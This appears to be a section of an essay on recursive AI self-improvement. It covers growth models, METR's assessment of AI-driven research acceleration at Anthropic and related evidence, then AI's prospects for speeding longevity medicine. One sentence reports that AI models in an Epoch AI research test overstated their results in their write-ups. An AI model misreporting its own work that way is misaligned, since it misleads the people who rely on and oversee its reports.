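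The spread can easily be reproduced from figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, so a tripling of research effort each year is a reasonable guess. Estimates of software progress vary far more. In one widely used estimate, the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, which makes r equal to 1. Another finds that efficiency improves only 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones, which gives about 0.8 and 0.4. A 2026 estimate of tenfold a year, which covers every stage of a model's development and not only the initial training, gives about 2.1. This range includes both a loop that fades and one that accelerates strongly.

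### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Equations with a fixed exponent leave no middle ground. Growth above p = 1 is always singular, even at p = 1.001. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. His simplest counterexample is

dA/dt = A·log A

The percentage growth rate here is log A, which rises by the same amount with each doubling of A. Doublings therefore get shorter, roughly in the pattern 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, which is 12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A hundred such doublings would take a little over five years. But the total time grows without limit as doublings continue, so A stays finite at every date and there is no singularity, even though A eventually outgrows every exponential.

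In general, growth is singular exactly when the times taken by an endless series of small gains add up to a finite total. Ord suggests that A·log A might arise if A researchers work on AI and each learns a little from the others, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil also preferred this form, because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that equations of this kind occupy a narrow range, and that slightly more duplicated effort or slightly scarcer ideas would push growth out of it.

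The zone is much wider when we account for the time each improvement takes. In a differential equation, every tiny gain in A immediately speeds up the next. In practice, an AI system has to help design a successor, and developers have to train that successor before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Suppose each trip adds A² to A, which corresponds to p = 2 in the differential equation. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. If each trip takes three months, this growth takes 15 months, but A never becomes infinite, because only finitely many trips fit into a finite time and each adds a finite amount. Singular growth requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period. Ord proves that this condition and A rising without limit are together necessary and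 sufficient. The size of each gain hardly matters. Whether each trip adds 1 to A or multiplies it by an enormous factor, a singularity occurs only if the trips get short fast enough.

A lower limit on the generation time would eventually stop growth from accelerating, though growth could still be extraordinarily fast. If each doubling in the last row of the table is one trip round the loop, then with no limit the trips take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, which sums to 24 months. If no trip can take less than three months, perhaps because training a new model takes that long, the first three doublings still happen on schedule, by month 21. The fourth arrives at month 24, when A is 16 times its starting level. Another doubling then follows every three months, so A grows 16-fold each year, reaching 256 times its starting level at month 36 and about 65,000 times at the end of year five.

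Ord thinks such a floor is likely. The loops differ greatly in length. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades, improving pretraining takes months, and an AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that organises its work. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out unless the other parts improve too. He therefore considers it plausible that progress starts as an exponential driven by human researchers, accelerates as AI takes over their work, settles into a much faster exponential once the generation time stops falling, and then levels off at some ceiling.

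A company could be well into the accelerating phase without anyone knowing how it will end. If monthly growth starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points every month, A never becomes infinite, even though the first few months look like the start of a singularity. Liu, Feng and colleagues note in *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) that larger gains in one generation need not make the next generation arrive sooner. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether those times are getting shorter.

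The choice of scale matters less for this question than it did for Thorstad's evidence from chess, because if a quantity reaches infinity on a given date, its logarithm reaches infinity on the same date. One exception is when A is the average time a system works on a set of tasks before it makes a mistake. A then becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on those tasks, but Ord points out that the system might still be worse than a person at everything else.

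### How strong the loop is now

The model with L = C·A assumes that AI has already replaced human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to ask how strong the loop is while people and AI systems work together. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and all else stays the same. If doubling the number of tractors always doubled a harvest, the elasticity of the harvest to tractors would be 1.

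To find the strength of a loop, one multiplies the elasticities along it. For AI research, growth in efficiency sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Eth and Davidson call the return to research r. Their simple model assumes that a 1% gain in efficiency gives exactly 1% more AI labour. The other two factors then multiply to 1, so whether self-improvement accelerates or fades depends only on r. Cunningham and colleagues try to replace that assumption with measured values for the two factors.

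They set the return to research at 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which makes the elasticity about 6.5 in their units. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if one more point of capability raises research productivity by at least 15%, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. One point is the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the loop would have been strong enough if switching from the first to the second had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

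No study measures that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not shown that AI helped engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, well below the threshold of 1.

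With a loop of 0.6, an outside improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.6%, then another 0.36%, and so on, until the total reaches about 2.5%. More computing power and more human researchers would therefore eventually produce about two and a half times as much progress as they would without the loop. But progress would slow if those inputs stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough and give several reasons not to rely on it. The engineers probably overestimated their gains. If AI only doubled their productivity, the figure would fall to about 4% a point and the strength of the loop to about 0.3. Speeding up engineering tasks also raises total research output by a smaller proportion, because labour is only one input to research.

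The result could also cross the threshold if software efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would make the return to research 2.1 and the loop's strength about 1.2. These figures may be too high, because research effort has probably also grown more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

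The 9% is also an average over more than a year of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight of the 16 points, the effect would be about 19% for each of those points, which is above the threshold. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that their model does not rule one out in the near future. Their evidence supports that conclusion, although the data are not precise enough to support a figure as exact as 0.6.

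### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

AI researchers need to test their ideas, and testing ideas about large models takes a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* acknowledges that in the simple growth model, all progress comes from labour. If experiments also matter and software progress doesn't greatly reduce the computing power they need, the model overstates the case for an explosion. But the model also assumes that the stock of computing power never grows, which understates the case.

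*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the answer depends on how easily labour can substitute for computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, a company with plenty of labour can make do with little computing power. When σ is below 1, each input is of limited use without the other. The table shows what happens to total research effort if labour rises 100-fold while computing power stays the same, assuming the two inputs start equal and carry equal weight.

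| σ | Research effort after a 100-fold rise in labour | What singular growth requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 2 times as high, close to its maximum | β below 0: ideas get easier to find |
| 1 | 10 times as high | λ more than twice β |
| 2.58 | About 35 times as high | λ greater than β |

If σ is below 1, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research effort past a fixed ceiling. Growth could then become singular only if ideas got easier to find. But in that case, a fixed team of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

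The estimate of σ comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This puts σ at an estimated 2.58, which means labour and computing power are good substitutes.

They then tried a second version. Experiments at nearly full scale need more computing power as models grow, so research may depend on the number of such experiments rather than on raw computing power. The cost of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages, the opposite of the price trend in the first version, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.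 More efficient software does not remove this limit, because it makes full-scale training runs and experiments more powerful in equal proportion, leaving the number of experiments unchanged.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not change σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it shifted over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong. The first also depends on how they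 calculate the price of computing power. Another method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the crucial value of 1, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

People who doubt that the bottleneck will limit progress expect AI researchers to get more from experiments. They could choose more promising ideas, design tests more carefully, or learn from small experiments what would happen at full scale. If a test at one-thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-scale one, the same computing power can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed advantage does not change the conditions for an explosion. To escape the bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests.

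Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates what happens after AI takes over AI research. In the simulation, software progress depends on both labour and computing power for experiments, and the supply of computing power never grows. Davidson and Houlden still think there is about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. The forecast shows that a fixed supply of computing power need not prevent a large acceleration, but it can't show that labour really can substitute for experiments well enough.

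There is also evidence that many past software improvements worked only because companies kept training larger models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms have improved much faster for large training runs than for small ones. If this is true of AI research in general, better algorithms will eventually stop helping unless computing power grows too. Another explanation, offered by Cunningham and colleagues, is that companies may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build them. If computing power were fixed, companies would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

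*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research literature, calls the split between Whitfill and Wu's two results the empirical crux of the debate. More years of the same price data are unlikely to resolve it, because the two versions differ in what they count as an input. An experiment could resolve it if companies randomly gave some teams more researchers or AI labour and others more computing power, then compared their progress. As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

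The supply of computing power can also grow, because better AI earns money that can buy more chips. The version of the model that includes this adds the strength of these economic loops to that of the research loop. With the research loop at 0.6, the economic loops would need to supply another 0.4 for acceleration to sustain itself. Nobody has good estimates of their strength. Cunningham and colleagues say that individual AI companies clearly benefit from such loops already, but expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the research loop.

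### Narrow and broad gains

Cunningham and colleagues model an AI that improves quickly at AI research but not at much other work. They separate narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which helps with economically valuable work in general. Of the two, only narrow capability appears in the condition for accelerating efficiency. Software for training AI could therefore improve faster and faster while the rest of the economy saw little change.

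The reason could be that some work is easier to check. In mathematics, games and much of programming, an AI can learn from thousands of quick tests. Advising a patient or managing a factory gives slower and less clear feedback, and data for such tasks may be scarce. Ord argues that even unlimited computing power might not help today's training methods in fields where no clear procedure can rate the results.

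Uneven ability can also stall the research loop by creating the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. The first tenfold improvement saves $45 million and the next saves only $4.5 million, after which the other process accounts for almost the entire bill. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which efficiency accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve the other process. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip.

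They expect AI to help most with improvements that are cheap to verify, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new model designs, which researchers can judge only after expensive tests. They therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But a narrow acceleration could spread, because an AI searching for ways to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Either could quickly make AI better at work where data are scarce.

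## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research

The growth equations depend on how much faster the leading AI companies' research goes with better AI, which only those companies are well placed to measure. The most detailed evidence so far comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

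The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the analysis. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

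In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. The team was not unanimous, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

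The public part of the case for a speedup is a trend in model scores. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included models that Anthropic never released, dating them by when most employees could use them. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. If that is right, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

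The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters because how much a model has improved by solving the hardest tasks depends on how much harder they are than the rest. Chalmers and Thorstad ran into the same problem, because nobody has a natural unit of intelligence.

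The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this could be because Anthropic's index underrated the company's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The graph could also be read as showing a one-time leap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one leap, with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The newer unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. A user of the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph in several ways and found that a leap at Mythos fits well if progress afterwards is also 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before, which is a smaller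 acceleration than a steeper line without a leap would show.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. On the central estimate, AI raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and other causes added the remaining 0.2. METR calls the 80% figure a substantially uncertain judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more of them with AI.

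METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. But companies also need computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test their ideas. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

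software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If AI multiplies research labour by 2.5 and a company increases its research computing power by the same factor, software progress also becomes 2.5 times as fast. However, the added computing power accounts for 45% of that gain, measured in doublings. Tadepalli calculates that, after allowing for the contribution of computing power, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

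He infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, so the size of the correction is uncertain. A defender of METR's figure could also reply that AI deserves some credit for computing power that it made worth buying. That reply is reasonable as part of an explanation of why Anthropic sped up, but it is less helpful for judging whether the acceleration could sustain itself without a growing supply of computing power.

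### The redacted evidence

Outsiders can't check most of the case. METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

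The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the METR finding most relevant to Thorstad's objections, but readers can check little of the evidence for it.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic before, which is some reason to trust METR. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that catastrophic risk from AI-automated research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, but judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

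The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy's threshold is progress at twice the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the gain from AI was large but short of a doubling. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, and it acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

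In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early warning threshold by then, but METR's uncertainty range is too wide for anyone to say with much confidence whether it had.

### Faster coding and faster research

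Other measures give much larger numbers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as they had before AI tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that standard economic models still imply that coding agents at least doubled each researcher's output. His calculation, which some of his colleagues disagree with, assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

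In informal emoji-reaction polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this result as very loose evidence, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. In a broader survey by METR (2026), respondents reported that AI tools gave them a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of what they produced.

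Direct measurement is difficult too. In a trial in early 2025, METR (2026) found that software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR thinks AI probably did speed up developers in early 2026, but its later trial gives only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

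Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, it is compatible with METR's figure of two. Suppose an experiment takes two days to program and eight days to run. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the experiment takes a little over eight days instead of ten, a speedup of about 22%. Researchers can then run more experiments side by side, but only if they have the computing power, and the extra experiments may not produce anything useful.

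Greenblatt suggested a stricter test of productivity in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By this test, AI speeds up labour fourfold if the company would be equally happy to give up AI and have its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. He considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level. Eight times as much code doesn't show that they had, because programmers can produce code faster without thinking faster.

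### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

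A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, seemed to say the opposite. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. As ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort to keep up its old pace, and AI may have supplied that extra effort. The trend would then stay straight even though progress would have slowed without AI. Alternatively, the situation may have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely about a product he wanted to promote. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but the company itself designed the index behind this trend.

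The figures for Anthropic also use different baselines. METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past, while Anthropic's August statement, as Benzinga (2026) reported it, concerned how fast the work would go without AI. AI contributes more than the comparison with the past shows if Anthropic's progress would otherwise have slowed, and less if hiring and extra computing power would have sped it up anyway.

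### Tests of original research

Both companies' indices mostly measure how well a finished model performs. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could do a difficult part of the research themselves. It asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated the results.

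Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. Failing the test is also weak evidence that a model can't invent such methods, because the test covers a single invention and many good human researchers would also fail to come up with a particular breakthrough on demand.

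Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of work on a question they have already answered. However, Epoch AI found the same split between competent engineering and unacceptable research.

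AI does much better on tasks that a computer can score. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Timing the code shows whether an attempt worked, and the model can try again immediately.

Automatic checks can also overstate a model's ability. METR's *Notes* summarises a study in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a well-known benchmark. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether they could replace its staff. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the answer was "not yet".

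METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with this. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. A company can therefore double its pace with AI that is poor at original research, because people choose the questions and decide which results to believe, while AI shortens the work in between. Progress will eventually be limited by how quickly people can make these decisions, unless AI learns to make them too.

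Differences between companies may explain the rest. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different models, divide their computing power differently and measure progress on different scales. Epoch AI tested public models, while Anthropic's staff had access to newer, stronger ones that had not been released.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Her estimate has several steps:

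| What speeds up | By how much | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AI progress | 2 times | METR's central conclusion is right |
| Software improvements | 2–3 times | Computing power for training keeps growing at its old rate |
| Research labour, at the start of the acceleration | 4–9 times | Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour gets the boost |
| Research labour now | About 10 times | Ideas have become harder to find since then |

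The figure rises from 2 to as much as 3 because progress comes partly from software and partly from larger training runs. If the two used to contribute equally and training runs keep growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra then squares the range because, with equal weights, research output rises only with the square root of labour. She notes that the final figure of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but says the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

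The squaring is the weakest step. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic increased its research computing power along with its labour, a 2- to 3-fold rise in software progress needs only a 2- to 3-fold rise in both, and the staff poll no longer counts as confirmation. The step also assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree about that. If it can't, software progress couldn't triple without more experiments. We therefore can't tell from METR's figure whether AI labour made up for limited computing power or Anthropic simply bought more of it.

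Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, so that faster progress produces better AI, which speeds up progress again. She writes that a naive extrapolation from that assumption leads to superintelligence within a year.

At twice its old pace, Anthropic made about 24 months' worth of progress in 12 months. Suppose the pace doubles each time it completes another 24 months' worth. The next block would take six months, the one after that three, then one and a half, and so on. Infinitely many blocks would fit into the next 12 months, making this another case of singular growth.

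If each block raises the pace by only 10%, the next block takes about 11 months, the one after that about 10, and the same endless series takes ten years. An outsider with last year's data could hardly tell the two cases apart. The pace might also stay at double the old rate, and the coming year would then bring two more years' worth of progress, as the last one did.

Cotra's own reasoning gives a reason for caution. She estimates that the boost to labour has to rise from 4–9 times to about 10 times just to hold progress at its new rate, because people use up the easy ideas sooner. For progress to speed up again, AI's help has to grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues express the same condition as a gain of at least 15% in research productivity per point of capability. METR's public figures aren't enough to determine whether Anthropic meets it.

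### Naam's sceptical case

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam took the opposite side in his essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He had earlier questioned the evidence from Mythos Preview. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model, he used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale. The concern was that Anthropic may tune its models more to its internal benchmarks, which would make a new model look better on Anthropic's own index than it is.

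METR's results partly support that worry. The acceleration shrinks from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, so much of it may depend on how Anthropic measures progress. But 1.4 is still an acceleration, and one of METR's two explanations, that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, is the opposite of the sceptic's.

Another possible explanation in the same analysis of Mythos Preview was that Anthropic had simply trained an unusually large model. Progress would then slow towards its old pace once computing power returned to its trend. But Anthropic's newer internal models have kept up the faster pace, and METR, which saw the training figures, is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

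The public rankings are better evidence for the sceptical view. If self-improvement had taken off at one company, that company should be pulling ahead of the others. Mantell and Stewart report that in October, Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and was closer to the top than any Gemini model had been since February, although Google DeepMind had reported no speed-up. This evidence is limited because the ranking leaves out stronger models that Anthropic holds, and OpenAI may also have accelerated.

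The measurements so far support Naam on the question in his title. Anthropic has compressed two years of progress into one, which is less than the compression of years into months that Chan and colleagues require. No public evidence shows AI rising rapidly to far beyond human level. But the absence of an explosion so far is weak evidence against a future one, since an accelerating feedback loop can look ordinary for a long time before it becomes dramatic. The speed-up was also larger than some well-informed people expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

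### Accelerated or still accelerating

AI has likely sped up research at Anthropic. The size of the speedup is uncertain, but it is probably less than a factor of two after subtracting the effects of hiring and extra computing power. It is unclear whether other companies have gained as much. An intelligence explosion would require the pace to keep rising. METR's main analysis fits one straight line to the scores before October 2025 and a steeper one to the scores after it, which describes a single acceleration and can't show whether progress is still accelerating.

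dprkay suspects that it is. On this reading, the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached two. The data are too noisy to confirm this, and dprkay lists reasons why the rise might stop. One is cost. At OpenAI, the heaviest users among the researchers were getting through about $7,500 worth of AI output a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier, and even with a large discount that could double only a few more times before it became unaffordable.

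More scores from unreleased models would help settle the matter, as would figures on computing power for experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how they allocate their computing power, and a measure of how well people oversee AI agents. But Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already score too close to the maximum to show further gains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the research abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure as they improve. A second doubling of the pace could therefore be harder to detect than the first.

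## Long life, uploading and merger with machines

A superintelligence would at first be only software, while the transhumanist hopes of long life, uploading and merger with machines all involve bodies and brains. Faster thinking would shorten some of the steps towards each, but others, such as waiting to see whether patients live longer, depend on the pace of biological processes.

### A century of biology in ten years

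In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that biotechnology, and later robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream, would stop ageing and then reverse it. In the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects the most health-conscious people to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2030, after which medicine would add at least a year to their remaining life expectancy every year. The first treatments need not be very good, because someone who gains twenty years from a crude treatment may live to receive a better one. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey agreed with the bioethicist Leon Kass that a modest success in extending life could well lead to much larger ones.

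Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former biologist, makes a more detailed case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guesses that it would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. In his view, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and he thinks cleverer researchers could make them at least ten times as often. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, and that many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor.

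CRISPR also shows how long it can take to turn a discovery into a treatment. Researchers demonstrated in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in late 2023. Amodei allows for such delays. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days, and he is very skeptical that AI could fit a century of progress in biology into one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them.

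### Waiting for patients

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and seven of those are spent waiting for patients' outcomes. If AI did the other three years of work instantly, development would still take seven years, which is only about 1.4 times faster. To make it ten times faster, the developers would also have to cut the seven years of waiting to one.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that gradually scars the lungs, is a real example. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the drug's biological target and the molecule itself. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that identifying the drug candidate took 18 months, and that the first small tests in people were finished 30 months after the search began. In the next trial, 17 of the 71 patients took a placebo and the rest took one of three doses. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that in the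 group on 60 milligrams once a day, the amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks.

That group had only 18 people, too few to reveal rare side effects, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer. Researchers have to answer such questions in Phase 3, the large trial that regulators normally require before approval. Insilico announced its Phase 3 trial in July 2026 and dosed the first patient on September 9, according to the company's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. That would be at least twice as long as the search for the molecule took.

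Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on weak drugs. The number of patients a trial needs rises with the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works half as well needs about four times as many patients. Drugs that work very well get through trials faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Once AI produces strong treatments, he expects developing a drug to take about a year from start to finish, which would leave time for several rounds of improvement in a decade.

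But the vaccines were also quicker to test, because during a pandemic enough unvaccinated volunteers fall ill within months to show whether a vaccine works. Even a treatment that slows ageing extremely well can't be tested this quickly, because few healthy fifty-year-olds, treated or not, will die in the first several years. AI could run a hundred such trials side by side, which would raise the chance that one of them succeeds but wouldn't produce the first result any sooner.

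Researchers wouldn't have to wait for the outcome if they had a reliable substitute for it. Amodei hopes AI will build animal, cell or computer models that better predict what happens in people. He guesses that the most important missing piece may be a biomarker of ageing, a measurement that shows within months whether a treatment is slowing the process. A drug must not be able to improve this biomarker without also slowing ageing.

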